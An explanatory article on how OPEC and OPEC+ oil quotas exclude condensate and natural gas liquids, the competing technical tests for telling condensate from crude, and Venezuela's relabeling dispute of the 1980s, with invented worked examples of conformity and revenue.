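# Condensate, Natural Gas Liquids and Other Definitional Loopholes in Oil Quotas

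## How oil quotas work and which liquids they count

An oil quota is the maximum amount of crude oil a country has agreed to produce, stated in barrels per day (b/d). The quotas with the most influence on the world price come from the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) and from OPEC+, a wider alliance that includes Russia, Kazakhstan and other producers. These quotas cover only crude oil. Two lighter liquids, condensate and natural gas liquids (NGLs), are produced along with natural gas, and a country can produce as much of either as it likes without exceeding its quota. Producers have taken advantage of this since the 1980s, sometimes by investing in the uncounted liquids and sometimes by arguing that oil they already pumped was not crude.

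### OPEC, OPEC+ and the quota

Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded OPEC in Baghdad in September 1960, when a few Western companies dominated the oil market. *Exclusive-US pushed Venezuela, Iraq to consider leaving OPEC, sources say*, by Ghaddar, Rasheed and Parraga, lists 11 current members and four departures since 2019: Qatar, Ecuador, Angola and, in 2026, the United Arab Emirates (UAE). OPEC+ took shape in late 2016, when OPEC and outside producers led by Russia signed the Declaration of Cooperation.

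Members work together to hold oil back. Business Today's *OPEC+ delays 2027 oil output decision as Iraq challenges production review* explains that higher output tends to push prices down and cuts tend to push them up. A group with a large enough share of supply can therefore sell somewhat less oil for more money. But each member would do better still if the others cut and it didn't. A country that quietly pumps an extra 50,000 b/d keeps all the revenue from those barrels, while the whole group bears the slightly lower price. Quotas exist to stop this, but a member can make much the same gain without breaking its quota by selling more of a liquid that the quota doesn't count.

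OPEC agreed on its first quotas in March 1982. John Kemp of Reuters, writing with data up to 2016, notes that OPEC has since always set them on output, not exports. A barrel that Saudi Arabia burns in its own power stations in August therefore counts the same as a barrel it ships abroad. The quotas apply to crude oil and exclude condensate and other NGLs. Ministers still use this wording in the statement quoted in Rigzone's *OPEC+ Reaffirms Decision to Pause Production Hikes*, where they reaffirm "the level of overall crude oil production" for the participating countries.

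OPEC+ calls a country's quota its "required production". Seven members have been reviewing theirs month by month. Rigzone's *OPEC+ 7 Decide to Boost Production Quota* (2026) gives the figures they set for September 2026, and Xinhua's *OPEC+ to maintain oil output for 3rd consecutive month in December* (2026) reports that they kept the same figures for December:

| Country | Required production, December 2026 (b/d) |
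|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 10,478,000 |
| Russia | 9,949,000 |
| Iraq | 4,431,000 |
| Kuwait | 2,676,000 |
| Kazakhstan | 1,628,000 |
| Algeria | 1,007,000 |
| Oman | 841,000 |
| Total | 31,010,000 |

Some participants have no quota. Mexico has none, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), although OPEC includes Mexican output in its total for the alliance. Venezuela, whose production collapsed under sanctions and mismanagement, last had a quota in 2017-2018, at around 2 million b/d. A source told Ghaddar and colleagues that it is unlikely to get a new one until it pumps that much again. In September 2026 it pumped about 1.2 million b/d. Venezuela's membership also came into doubt in 2026, when the Trump administration encouraged it to consider leaving OPEC and stopped it from paying its annual dues. At the end of November it was still a member, and OPEC had no plan to expel it over the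 unpaid dues.

### Baselines and conformity

OPEC+ calculates each member's cut from a baseline, which is a reference level of output. Ministers agree on a cut, and each member subtracts its share from its baseline to get its quota. Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* distinguishes four numbers that can all differ: a country's capacity (what it could produce over the long term), its baseline (the figure members negotiate), its quota, and its actual output.

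A hypothetical country with a baseline of 1,000,000 b/d that agrees to cut 10 percent has a quota of 900,000 b/d. If its negotiators had won a baseline of 1,100,000 b/d, the same 10 percent cut would have left a quota of 990,000 b/d. The country could then sell 90,000 b/d more without drilling a well, which largely explains why members fight so hard over baselines.

Conformity is the cut a member actually made divided by the cut it promised, as a percentage:

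conformity = (baseline − actual crude output) ÷ (baseline − quota) × 100

If the invented country, with its original baseline of 1,000,000 b/d, pumps 920,000 b/d, it has cut 80,000 of the promised 100,000, so its conformity is 80 percent. Conformity would be 100 percent at 900,000 b/d, 130 percent at 870,000, and zero at 1,000,000.

Because the formula divides by the cut rather than by total output, small changes in measured crude have a large effect on conformity. Here 20,000 b/d is about 2 percent of what the country pumps but 20 points of conformity. If its officials could get that 20,000 b/d accepted as condensate, conformity would rise from 80 to 100 percent without any reduction in pumping. The formula also counts involuntary losses as cuts, so a country whose wells fail or whose ports close can score well above 100 percent without deliberately holding back any oil.

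The Joint Ministerial Monitoring Committee oversees this system. It meets every two months with support from the OPEC Secretariat, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns*. Members that exceed their quotas are expected to make extra cuts later to compensate. The seven countries in the table have confirmed that they intend to compensate in full for any overproduction since January 2024, Rigzone reports.

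Only the producing country really knows how much its wells produce, and Kemp complains that it reports late. OPEC therefore judges members by an average of estimates from "secondary sources", which are outside agencies and consultancies such as the price-reporting firm Argus. Members also send OPEC their own figures, which sometimes differ widely from these estimates.

### Crude oil, condensate and natural gas liquids

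Petroleum is a mixture of hydrocarbons, molecules of carbon and hydrogen that range from very light (methane, the main part of natural gas) to very heavy. Underground, the mixture is hot and under great pressure. The industry classifies each part of it by whether it is liquid or gas underground and whether it stays that way as it rises to the surface.

Crude oil is petroleum that is liquid in the reservoir and stays liquid at the surface. It usually contains dissolved gas, which bubbles out as the pressure drops. Producers call this associated gas because it unavoidably comes with the oil.

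Condensate is a vapor mixed with natural gas in the reservoir, and it turns liquid as the mixture reaches the surface and cools. According to *Taking the pain out of oil quotas*, an article in The National from around 2009, operators remove the liquid and sell it separately because it would otherwise condense inside the pipelines and obstruct the flow. For a long time they regarded it mostly as a nuisance. It could even condense underground and block gas from reaching the wells, sometimes killing a field that its operator had drained too fast.

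Buyers then came to like condensate because it is low in sulfur, travels through the same pipelines and tankers as crude, and suits refineries that lack the equipment for heavier, dirtier oil. It is also a source of naphtha, a light liquid that petrochemical plants use as a raw material. By the time of that article it sold for more than the benchmark crudes, which mattered a good deal because producers could pump it without limit.

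NGLs are lighter than condensate and include ethane, propane and butane. They mostly stay in the gas after the condensate drops out, and processing plants then separate them. Ethane feeds petrochemical plants, while propane and butane also serve as heating and cooking fuel. NGLs can replace some products that refineries make from crude, but a refinery can't simply run ethane in place of crude the way it can run condensate. Condensate is therefore a much closer substitute than ethane for crude counted under a quota.

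The quota counts crude oil but exempts condensate and natural gas liquids (NGLs). Crude and these exempt liquids together make up total liquids. Statistics often include condensate in NGLs, so a reported rise in "NGLs" may be largely condensate.

Suppose the invented country also produces 200,000 b/d of exempt liquids. It makes its full crude cut of 100,000 b/d while a new gas project raises its exempt liquids to 250,000 b/d. Its conformity is 100 percent, but its total liquids output has fallen by only 50,000 b/d, half of what a reader would expect from the conformity figure.

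### Why the quota leaves them out

The usual explanation for leaving condensate and NGLs out of quotas is that they come up with gas, so capping them would also cap gas. An operator can't shut off the condensate and keep the gas flowing, short of pumping the liquid back underground. According to The National, OPEC has had to ignore condensate in setting crude targets because it is a by-product of gas production, and this lets members develop their gas independently of their oil. They want the gas for power stations and for industries that make them less dependent on selling crude.

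Saudi Arabia's gas program shows how closely gas and condensate production can be linked. In 2003 the kingdom was short of gas for electricity and invited foreign companies to explore the Rub al Khali desert. They would get only the subsidized domestic price for any gas they found, $0.75 per thousand cubic feet less transport costs, but they could sell condensate at international prices. So the companies looked mainly for condensate. A limit on condensate would have removed most of their reason to drill.

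The same contracts gave Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, the right to develop any crude oil that the foreign companies found. When a venture led by Russia's Lukoil struck light liquids, Lukoil and Aramco reportedly had to discuss whether the find was oil with associated gas or gas with an unusually large amount of condensate. No quota was at stake, but the discussion shows that the answer may not be obvious even to engineers working on the well.

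Excluding natural gas liquids (NGLs) made little difference when OPEC adopted quotas. By Kemp's figures, OPEC members produced 1.0 million b/d of NGLs and 25.4 million b/d of crude in 1980, or about one barrel of NGLs for every 25 of crude. By 2016 they produced 5.8 million b/d of NGLs and 33.3 million b/d of crude, or about one barrel for every six. Kemp thinks the system originally made sense but now looks increasingly outdated, partly because NGL output has grown relative to crude and partly because members consume much more of their own oil.

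The gas argument is a good one against a separate cap on condensate but a weaker one against a single limit on total liquids. Under a single limit, a member could produce all the gas it wanted by giving up a barrel of crude for each extra barrel of condensate. This would make gas more expensive to develop but would not cap it. However, the countries with the most gas would lose the most, and OPEC can't change its rules without them. The National says producers will not willingly give up the freedom they have under the current rules. The argument is also weaker for oil fields, where associated gas and its NGLs rise and fall with the crude, so a crude quota already restrains them.

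How much the exemption offsets a cut depends on the year. Around 2009, when OPEC was cutting to support prices, members' crude under quota fell by 9 percent from the previous year's average while their output of NGLs and unconventional oils rose by nearly 9 percent, according to OPEC figures in The National. Because the crude base was far larger, the share of members' liquids under quota fell by only two points, to 86 percent. Based on that share, the extra uncounted liquids made up for only about a seventh of the lost crude.

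### Where the quotas stand in December 2026

The UAE left OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026 amid friction with Saudi Arabia over how much it could pump, and the seven remaining countries in the monthly group kept raising their quotas until September. By then they had reversed two rounds of cuts made since 2023, according to Mint's *OPEC+ fails to agree on 2027 oil output plan*, while a third round from 2022, originally 2 million b/d, stayed in force. Many of the increases did not raise output, because the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February, blocked exports through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Saudi Arabia reported output of 6.3 million b/d in April, its lowest since 1990, and Kuwait's fell to a quarter of its pre-war level, according to Rigzone's *Delegates Say OPEC+ Has Plan to Complete Series of Quota Hikes*. Much of that oil has since returned,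 but secondary sources still put Saudi output at about 9.19 million b/d in October, well below its quota, according to UA.News' *OPEC+ plans to maintain production targets in Q1 2027*. Johnston (2026), in *OPEC+ Data Deck (November 2026)*, notes that the kingdom's own number is notably higher. Iraq, an exception among the Gulf producers, was slightly over its quota in October at 4.49 million b/d, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iraq denies plans to leave or suspend OPEC membership*. The ministers met on 29 November and kept the quotas for the first quarter of 2027, but did not publish the usual list after Iraq objected to an audit of members' capacity that OPEC+ wants to use for its 2027 baselines, as Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026) report in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*. On 6 December the Russian deputy prime minister, Alexander Novak, confirmed in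 Sputnik's *Current OPEC+ Quotas Presently Set to Remain in Effect Next Year* (2026) that the existing quotas carry over into 2027 and that OPEC+ will not settle new ones until June.

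## The tests that separate condensate from crude oil

A liquid counts as condensate if it was a gas underground and as crude if it was already a liquid, but nobody can see that in a storage tank or a ship. Officials, auditors and traders therefore use other evidence: how light the liquid is, how much gas came up with it, which molecules it contains, where the operator separated it from the gas, and what the seller calls it. These tests give the same answer for most of the world's oil but different answers for very light oils, which are the ones producers argue about.

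### The state of the fluid in the reservoir

Petroleum engineers classify a reservoir fluid by comparing the reservoir's temperature with two temperatures that depend on the mixture. One is the critical temperature. In a reservoir cooler than this the mixture is a liquid, and bubbles of gas form in it as the pressure falls. In a hotter reservoir it is a gas. The other is the cricondentherm, the highest temperature at which the mixture can be part liquid and part gas. In *Volumetric and Phase Behavior of Oil and Gas Systems*, a chapter of a petroleum engineering monograph, the classes are:

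- oil, if the reservoir is cooler than the critical temperature
- gas condensate, if the reservoir is between the critical temperature and the cricondentherm
- wet gas, if the reservoir is hotter than the cricondentherm but some liquid forms at the surface
- dry gas, if the reservoir is hotter than the cricondentherm and no liquid forms at the surface

As an operator drains a gas condensate field, the pressure falls while the temperature stays about the same, and at a certain pressure droplets of liquid form in the rock. Engineers call this retrograde condensation because lower pressure normally turns liquid into gas. The liquid can block the wells if the operator drains the field too fast.

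Because the classes depend on temperature as well as on the mixture, identical petroleum can be classed as oil in one reservoir and gas condensate in another. A hypothetical mixture with a critical temperature of 120°C would be oil in a reservoir at 110°C and gas condensate in a deeper one at 130°C. The first barrels from the two fields would be the same liquid and sell to refiners at the same price, but only those from the cooler field would count toward a quota.

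Engineers determine whether a fluid is condensate or crude by measuring how a sample responds to changes in pressure and temperature. This pressure-volume-temperature (PVT) analysis can take several months, according to *Gas condensate properties* on PetroWiki, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' online reference. The operator usually holds both the sample and the results, so outsiders have to rely on what it reports. Nigeria's oil ministry cited a PVT analysis in 2020 when it argued that the country's Agbami field produced condensate, although the field's operator was selling the oil as crude. Testing a cargo can't settle such a dispute, because there is no widely agreed way to tell condensate from crude once the fluid has become a liquid, according to *Crude or condensate?* (George, 2017).

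### API gravity

API gravity is far easier to measure. An inspector can read it off a floating glass instrument in a few minutes. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the Department of Energy, gives the formula:

API gravity = (141.5 ÷ specific gravity) − 131.5

Specific gravity is the density of the liquid divided by the density of water, both at 60°F. Water has a specific gravity of 1, so its API gravity is 141.5 − 131.5, or 10 degrees. A light oil with a specific gravity of 0.79 has an API gravity of (141.5 ÷ 0.79) − 131.5, or 47.6 degrees. Brent and West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the two main benchmark crudes, are both around 40 degrees.

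Definitions differ on where to put the cutoff. In the 1980s, a Dutch firm that OPEC had hired to audit its members used one number and Venezuela used another, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). *Condensate*, Pyziur's (2015) primer for the research group EPRINC, uses a third. The oil service company Schlumberger publishes a range that starts higher still (quoted in S&P Global, 2020). Customs officials considered a much narrower range in a draft that appears in the World Customs Organization's *Classification of "Gas Condensates"* (1999).

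| Who | API gravity of condensate (degrees) |
|---|---|
| Venezuela, 1980s | above about 40 |
| *Volumetric and Phase Behavior of Oil and Gas Systems* | typically 40 to 60 |
| PetroWiki, for condensate separated at the well | 45 to 75 |
| OPEC's auditors, 1980s | above 47 |
| Pyziur | generally 48 or higher |
| Schlumberger | typically 50 to 120 |
| World Customs Organization, draft | 55 to 65 |

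The 47.6-degree oil in the example is condensate by the auditors' cutoff and crude by Schlumberger's range. No other cutoff would fix this, because condensate reservoirs yield liquids as heavy as 40 degrees, about the same as Brent and WTI. A cutoff of 50 would count toward the quota some liquid that was gas underground, while a cutoff of 40 would come close to exempting the benchmark crudes. Color doesn't separate the two either. PetroWiki describes the heavier condensates as black or nearly black, like crude, and some light oils are almost as clear as water.

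Reuters (2014), in a column on US rules, pointed out that any cutoff also gives producers a reason to claim that their light crude is condensate. They can also change the gravity by blending. If an operator mixes 80,000 b/d of 42-degree crude with 20,000 b/d of 60-degree condensate, the blend has a gravity of about 45.3 degrees. Under a 45-degree cutoff, all 100,000 b/d would count as condensate, although 80,000 b/d of it was liquid underground. Under a 50-degree cutoff, none of the blend would, and the operator would do better to keep the two streams separate.

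### Gas-oil ratio and chemical composition

The gas-oil ratio is the volume of gas a well produces per barrel of liquid, with both measured at surface conditions. Condensate reservoirs typically produce between 3,000 and 150,000 cubic feet of gas per barrel, according to *Volumetric and Phase Behavior of Oil and Gas Systems*. A well that produces 60 million cubic feet of gas and 10,000 barrels of liquid a day has a ratio of 6,000 cubic feet per barrel, so it looks like a condensate well.

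The gas-oil ratio fits the purpose of the exemption more closely, since the quota left condensate out because it came up with gas. But the ratio can rise while a field is still an oil field. As the pressure in the field falls, gas that was dissolved in the oil escapes inside the rock and flows to the wells more easily than the oil does. An operator can also raise the ratio by favoring the wells that produce the most gas.

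Outsiders often don't know the ratio. When a Nigerian minister suggested that oil from the new Egina field might be condensate, National Daily's *Crude oil* (2019), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, could only infer from the operator's press release, which didn't mention gas, that the field had little of it.

Composition is a more direct test of what the fluid is. Engineers measure the share of molecules with seven or more carbon atoms, written C7+. For fluids near the critical temperature, the monograph classifies those below about 12.5 percent C7+ as gas condensates and those between 12.5 and 17.5 percent as volatile oils, which are light oils with a lot of dissolved gas. These are percentages of the molecules in the whole reservoir fluid, including gas, so a laboratory can't measure them from the liquid alone. It needs a sample from the reservoir, or gas and liquid from the surface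 recombined in the right proportions. A small error in those proportions could move a fluid from 12 to 13 percent and change its classification from gas condensate to volatile oil.

Composition also affects what a refiner can make. Pyziur writes that naphtha generally makes up at least half of a condensate, with kerosene and diesel-type fuels as the rest. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Surge in NGL and tight-oil supplies creates worldwide 'light-ends space'*, a crude and a condensate can have the same API gravity, but the condensate will yield far more naphtha and far less fuel oil. A distillation test on a cargo could therefore help an inspector distinguish them when gravity doesn't. It is probably the best evidence available once the liquid has left the field, though somebody still has to choose a cutoff.

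Customs officials tried to define gas condensates in the late 1990s, after China proposed a separate tariff category for them. They mainly needed to distinguish condensates from refined products, rather than from crude. The draft description covered molecule size, color, and the share that boils off by about 200°C. China objected that these were not "hard" criteria that customs officers could apply. A scientific committee found almost no practical way to separate condensates from similar refined liquids, and the officials dropped the proposal from their next revision.

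### The place of separation and the seller's label

Other tests ignore the liquid's properties. US regulators, for example, have relied on where the operator separates it from the gas. Liquid that drops out in a simple separator near the well is lease condensate (a lease is the land a company has the right to drill). Liquid recovered at a gas processing plant is plant condensate, also called natural gasoline or pentanes plus. Pyziur notes that both kinds have the same uses, including thinning heavy crude so it will flow through a pipeline.

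Reuters traces this approach to a time when US governments regulated oil and gas separately, with different statutes, taxes and records for each. Officials can apply the rule without testing anything, by looking up which facility the liquid came from. But the operator chooses the equipment. If a company stops separating liquid at its wells and sends the whole stream to a plant down the pipeline, much of its lease condensate then counts as plant condensate.

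The last test is the name a cargo is sold under. Platts, the S&P Global service that is one of OPEC's secondary sources, counted Agbami as crude because Nigeria's state oil company and its foreign partners marketed it as crude. An outside agency that can't take samples can still apply this test from trade documents and company websites. However, a seller could probably change the name easily, since refiners care mostly about what a cargo yields. The name also doesn't reveal condensate that a producer has blended into its crude. George found that Nigerian companies often blended the two and did not track the amounts carefully, so the test counts some condensate as crude.

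### What OPEC adopted

OPEC's members disputed these tests in the late 1980s, after Venezuela had exempted part of its output by calling it condensate. A committee of technical experts was to meet in Vienna from 10 October 1988 to discuss production definitions, particularly condensate, according to *OPEC Technical Experts' Committee on Production Definitions To Meet on 10 October* (1988) in the trade weekly Middle East Economic Survey (MEES). Ministers settled the dispute at their Vienna conference in November 1989, according to MEES's *Venezuela and the Condensate Settlement* (1989).

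Accounts of what they agreed conflict. S&P Global describes a 1988 definition based mainly on the gas-to-liquids ratio and API gravity, along with various other tests. National Daily also dates the definition to 1988 and says it used API gravity, the gas-to-liquids ratio and the composition of the stream. *Condensates*, an investment commentary about Russia's position, describes a much simpler rule, adopted by OPEC in 1989, that condensate was any hydrocarbon liquid of 50 degrees or higher. Reuters wrote in 2014 that OPEC had "struggled and failed to agree on common definitions", whereas Argus Media's *Russia to raise condensate issue in Vienna*, from 2019, says OPEC adopted a common definition in the late 1980s to stop members from passing off crude as condensate.

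The combined test seems more likely. Both S&P Global and National Daily describe it, although they may have relied on the same original source. A simple 50-degree rule also fits badly with how the industry has classified actual oil. S&P Global puts Agbami at about 47.9 degrees and calls it very similar in quality to Akpo, another Nigerian stream, which all parties treat as condensate. Under a strict 50-degree rule, Akpo would probably be crude. Both accounts could be partly right, though this is a guess. Experts may have drafted a set of criteria in 1988, with 50 degrees as one of several, and ministers may have accepted them in 1989. None of these accounts quotes the wording that OPEC adopted.

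OPEC's own statistical publications give no such numbers. The *Annual Statistical Bulletin* (2011) defines crude oil by the reservoir test, without reference to gravity, gas-oil ratio or C7+. Its definition of natural gas liquids includes "field condensates" and covers reservoir gases that liquefy in lease separators and field facilities as well as in processing plants.

OPEC makes one exception, counting as crude the "small amounts" of liquid that separators recover from the gas of an oil well, but it gives no figure for "small". The same kind of liquid from the same kind of separator can therefore be crude or exempt, depending on whether the well is an oil well or a gas well. For a very light oil, classifying the well raises the original problem of telling condensate from crude. A note to the bulletin's table of past quotas puts Venezuela's 1983 quota at 1.7 million b/d "including condensates",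 which suggests that members did not always leave condensate out.

OPEC's *Annual Statistical Bulletin* (2020) repeats the definition of natural gas liquids, with a disclaimer that its definitions should not be regarded as authoritative. In 2017, George asked OPEC how it would define condensate if it had to determine Nigeria's output. A spokesman answered that it followed "international standards" such as those of the American Petroleum Institute. George points out that those standards depend on whether the oil was a gas when it came out of the ground. It is unconfirmed whether the rule that binds OPEC's members contains a number, or whether the agreement of the late 1980s still governs.

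### How other official bodies draw the line

Most statistics agencies count condensate from the well, called lease condensate, as crude oil. The EIA does so if companies later mix it into the crude stream, but it does not count liquids from gas processing plants. The Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI), an international database of oil statistics, also counts lease condensate as crude. APEC's *Monthly Oil*, a list of reporting definitions from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, gives the JODI categories, which define NGLs as the liquids from gas separation and processing plants. MEES remarked in 2018 that leaving wellhead condensate out of crude output is almost unique to OPEC.

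The invented country from the previous section pumps 900,000 b/d of crude, exactly its quota, and 200,000 b/d of exempt liquids. Suppose 150,000 b/d of those liquids drop out in separators at gas wells and the rest comes from processing plants. OPEC would record 900,000 b/d of crude, while JODI and the EIA would record 1,050,000, and each figure would be correct under its own definition. A newspaper that compared the JODI figure with the OPEC quota would wrongly report that the country was cheating by 150,000 b/d.

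Agencies also change their classifications. The EIA's glossary used to list lease condensate as a natural gas liquid, even though companies sold it mixed with crude. According to Pyziur, the EIA proposed moving it to crude in June 2013 because it never reached the markets for NGLs. Saudi Arabia's condensate is exempt from its OPEC quota, but in the 1990s the country told customs officials that its gas condensates belonged under the tariff heading for crude oil, since they had undergone only basic separation. The two positions are consistent because a tariff and a quota serve different purposes, so a country can sincerely classify the same liquid in two ways.

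The Canadian province of Alberta takes a more careful approach. AER's *Liquid Classification*, a flow chart from the Alberta Energy Regulator, starts with a clean, representative sample of the liquid and proceeds in steps:

1. If the density at 15°C is below 780 kilograms per cubic meter, the liquid is condensate. If it is above 800, it is crude. These limits correspond to about 50 and 45 degrees API.
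2. Between 780 and 800, the regulator looks at the share of very heavy molecules, those with 30 or more carbon atoms. Below 1 percent of the mass the liquid is condensate, and above 3 percent it is crude.
3. If that result is missing or inconclusive, the regulator uses viscosity, or resistance to flow, at 20°C. Below 1.5 millipascal-seconds the liquid is condensate, and above 2.2 it is crude.
4. If the viscosity falls in between, the regulator may ask for clarification, more samples or further studies.

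The 47.6-degree oil from the earlier example has a density of about 790 kg/m³, so Alberta would go on to step 2. Agbami would fall in the same range, where the published cutoffs differ most. Alberta doesn't decide these cases on gravity alone. It considers production volumes later, when it classifies the well.

OPEC could copy the chart, but it would be harder to apply because OPEC's secondary sources can't order a government to provide a new sample, as Alberta's regulator can with the companies it regulates.

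### The US ban on crude exports

The United States had the same problem with its limits on exports. Under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, passed after the Arab oil embargo, companies could not export most crude oil. The rules treated lease condensate as crude, so it could go only to Canada, but plant condensate counted as a refined product and could go anywhere. This hardly mattered until the shale boom. Pyziur estimates that US lease condensate output rose from almost 500,000 b/d in 2006 to 1.08 million b/d in 2014, when condensate sold for an average of $9.60 a barrel less than WTI. In June 2014 the Department of Commerce let two companies, Pioneer Natural Resources and Enterprise Products, export condensate that they had "stabilized" by removing the lightest gases and some impurities. Pyziur compares this to tapping a glass to get rid of a few bubbles. By February 2015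 they had shipped at least seven cargoes of about 450,000 barrels each, or roughly 15,000 b/d on average, a very small share of output. Exporters hoped for a general exemption, but the department had not accepted that stabilizing condensate was equivalent to distilling it.

Pyziur notes that OPEC's quotas reward producers for keeping condensate separate, while the US export ban rewarded blending it into crude, because blended oil could at least go to domestic refineries. US shale producers blended on a large scale, making some crudes so light that many refineries would take them only at a discount. Officials meanwhile looked for a better definition of condensate. The EIA held a closed workshop on the subject in October 2014, and some experts proposed a cutoff of 50 degrees. Washington lifted the ban in 2015 before anyone had settled on a definition, and companies could then export the liquid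 as either condensate or crude.

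## Relabeling existing output: Venezuela in the 1980s

The simplest way to gain from the condensate exemption is to lower the cutoff. A government that lowers it from 47 degrees API to 40 no longer counts the barrels in between toward its quota, while its wells produce the same oil as before. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia accused Venezuela of doing this in the 1980s, and OPEC argued about it until November 1989.

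### How moving the cutoff pays

The invented country has a baseline of 1,000,000 b/d and a quota of 900,000 b/d. If its wells produce 950,000 b/d of oil below 47 degrees, including 100,000 b/d between 40 and 47, its conformity under a 47-degree cutoff is 50 percent, because it has made half of the promised 100,000 b/d reduction. If its oil ministry adopts a 40-degree cutoff instead, it reports 850,000 b/d of crude and a conformity of 150 percent. It can then pump another 50,000 b/d of oil below 40 degrees and still claim to have met its quota exactly.

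This works only while the baseline still includes the relabeled barrels. If the other members recalculated the baseline with the 40-degree cutoff, it would fall to 900,000 b/d. The same 10 percent cut would leave a quota of 810,000 b/d, and the country would be over its limit again. A member that wants to relabel therefore does best to secure its baseline before changing its definition.

### Venezuela's condensate and its finances

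Venezuela badly needed barrels that it could sell outside its quota. Oil prices had collapsed in 1986. In a 1989 letter of intent, the government told the International Monetary Fund that the current-account deficit for 1986 to 1988 was almost $7.4 billion and that the country's reserves, apart from gold, were exhausted. Petroanalysis (2010), a collection of old Venezuelan newsletter items, reprints part of the letter. The state oil company, Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), could produce 2.7 million b/d, about a million more than the crude it planned to pump in 1989.

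The government was open about what it was doing. On 15 March 1988 the energy minister, Arturo Hernández Grisanti, told a congressional panel in Caracas that the country would earn less per barrel than expected, but that higher exports of condensate, which lay outside the quota of 1,571,000 b/d, would make up part of the loss (MEES, *Venezuela Cuts Estimate of 1988 Oil Income*, 1988).

Venezuela's condensate output rose sixfold between 1983 and June 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Divided OPEC Is Back to Basics*. PDVSA's annual report, summarized in MEES's *Venezuela Produced 1.71mn b/d of Crude Oil in 1988* (1989), gives 165,000 b/d for 1987 and 188,000 b/d for 1988. Together, the two sources imply output of about 30,000 b/d in 1983. At $16 a barrel, 188,000 b/d would have been worth about $1.1 billion a year.

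Venezuela was also looking for new condensate, so a sixfold rise from a small base doesn't prove relabeling. PDVSA planned to spend 1.86 billion bolívares in 1989 on exploration to add reserves of light and medium crude and condensate. Venezuela had relabeled nearly 160,000 b/d if the whole increase since 1983 was existing crude, and less if some of it came from newly developed gas fields. No published figure separates the two.

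By PDVSA's own numbers, Venezuela also overproduced ordinary crude. Its crude output averaged 1.71 million b/d in 1988, which was 139,000 above the quota even without condensate, assuming that the crude figure excludes condensate, which the company's report lists separately. Between 1987 and 1988 crude rose by about 180,000 b/d and condensate by only 23,000. With condensate included, output was 327,000 b/d above the quota, so the exemption made the excess look less than half as large as it was.

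The exemption may also have been newer than Venezuela's critics remembered. A note in OPEC's bulletin suggests that Venezuela's 1983 quota of 1.7 million b/d included condensate. If it did, Venezuela could sell more within the rules in 1988 than in 1983, even though its quota had fallen by 129,000 b/d, because it could add 188,000 b/d of condensate for a total of 1,759,000 b/d. But Bernard Mommer, a former PDVSA adviser who became one of the old company's harshest critics, writes in *Venezuela and OPEC, Fifty Years Later* that members agreed to leave condensate out when the quota system began in 1982. He had no obvious reason to excuse the company on this point.

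### The audit and the objections of 1988

In December 1987 OPEC's ministers decided to bring back production monitoring by an outside auditor. They hired the Dutch firm KMG-Klynveld Kraayenhof, which planned to send teams to all 13 members at the same time in mid-February and to report every month, according to MEES's *Audit Firm to Visit OPEC Member Countries* (1988). To measure crude output, the firm needed a dividing line between crude and condensate. It used 47 degrees API, while the trade press reported that Venezuela used about 40. The audit probably made this difference much harder for members to ignore.

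Kuwait and Saudi Arabia raised the matter at a special OPEC meeting in late April 1988, accusing Algeria as well as Venezuela. Both countries were among the strongest supporters of lower output and higher prices, which the Saudis opposed. The meeting had been called to consider an offer by Mexico and several other non-OPEC producers to cut their output if OPEC cut too, and Saudi Arabia successfully led the opposition. It suited the Saudis to point out that two of the countries asking everyone to cut were exempting some of their own oil.

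Vahan Zanoyan, an analyst at the Petroleum Finance Company in Washington, thought the definition would never have come up if members had been willing to settle more important disputes. Iraq, for example, had spent 18 months pumping as much as it could because it would not accept a smaller quota than Iran, with which it was at war. Some ministers were reportedly floating a plan to leave OPEC's actual output unchanged and divide the permitted total differently, partly to satisfy Venezuela, which wanted more. Zanoyan was probably right that the quarrel over the definition was partly a substitute for those disputes. But that doesn't make the complaint wrong, since 42-degree oil competes with other crude whatever the ministers' motives.

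The ministers met again in Vienna in June. They extended the 15.1 million b/d ceiling to the end of the year and left the definition unresolved.

### Kuwait's threat

The day after that meeting ended, the Kuwaiti oil minister, Sheikh Ali al-Khalifa al-Sabah, told reporters that Kuwait could adopt Venezuela's definition too. This would allow it to produce another 300,000 b/d, or about 30 percent more. "We would be getting what the others are getting," he said. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kuwait May Dump Oil on Market*, Saudi Arabia was believed to have given a similar warning privately, and the two countries together could add 1 million b/d just by changing their definition. That was nearly 7 percent of the ceiling.

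The newspaper doesn't report which Kuwaiti fields the 300,000 b/d would have come from, so it is hard to judge whether Kuwait had that much oil lighter than 40 degrees. But the threat didn't depend on having it, because once each government could write its own definition, Kuwait could have set the cutoff at 35 degrees instead of Venezuela's 40.

Rough arithmetic shows why relabeling spreads. Suppose oil sells for $16 a barrel and every extra million b/d lowers the price by $2, an invented figure. Venezuela sells its quota of 1.571 million b/d and could sell 150,000 more by relabeling. Kuwait sells 1 million b/d and could add 300,000, and Saudi Arabia could add 700,000.

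| Who relabels | Price per barrel | Venezuela's revenue (million $ a day) | Kuwait's revenue (million $ a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $16.00 | 25.1 | 16.0 |
| Venezuela | $15.70 | 27.0 | 15.7 |
| Kuwait and Saudi Arabia | $14.00 | 22.0 | 18.2 |
| All three | $13.70 | 23.6 | 17.8 |

Venezuela earns more by relabeling, regardless of what the two Gulf countries do. Kuwait also earns more when it joins in, so carrying out its minister's threat would have been profitable. But if all three relabel, OPEC's members as a group lose about $19 million a day, and those with no light oil to relabel lose the most. For a country selling 1 million b/d of heavy crude, revenue would fall from $16 million to $13.7 million a day, and it could respond only by openly breaking its quota.

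Most members had more to lose from other countries' relabeling than to gain from their own, which probably explains why so many wanted a strict rule. Sheikh Ali said that as many as 11 of the 13 members supported Kuwait's definition, though he was an interested party and may have been exaggerating.

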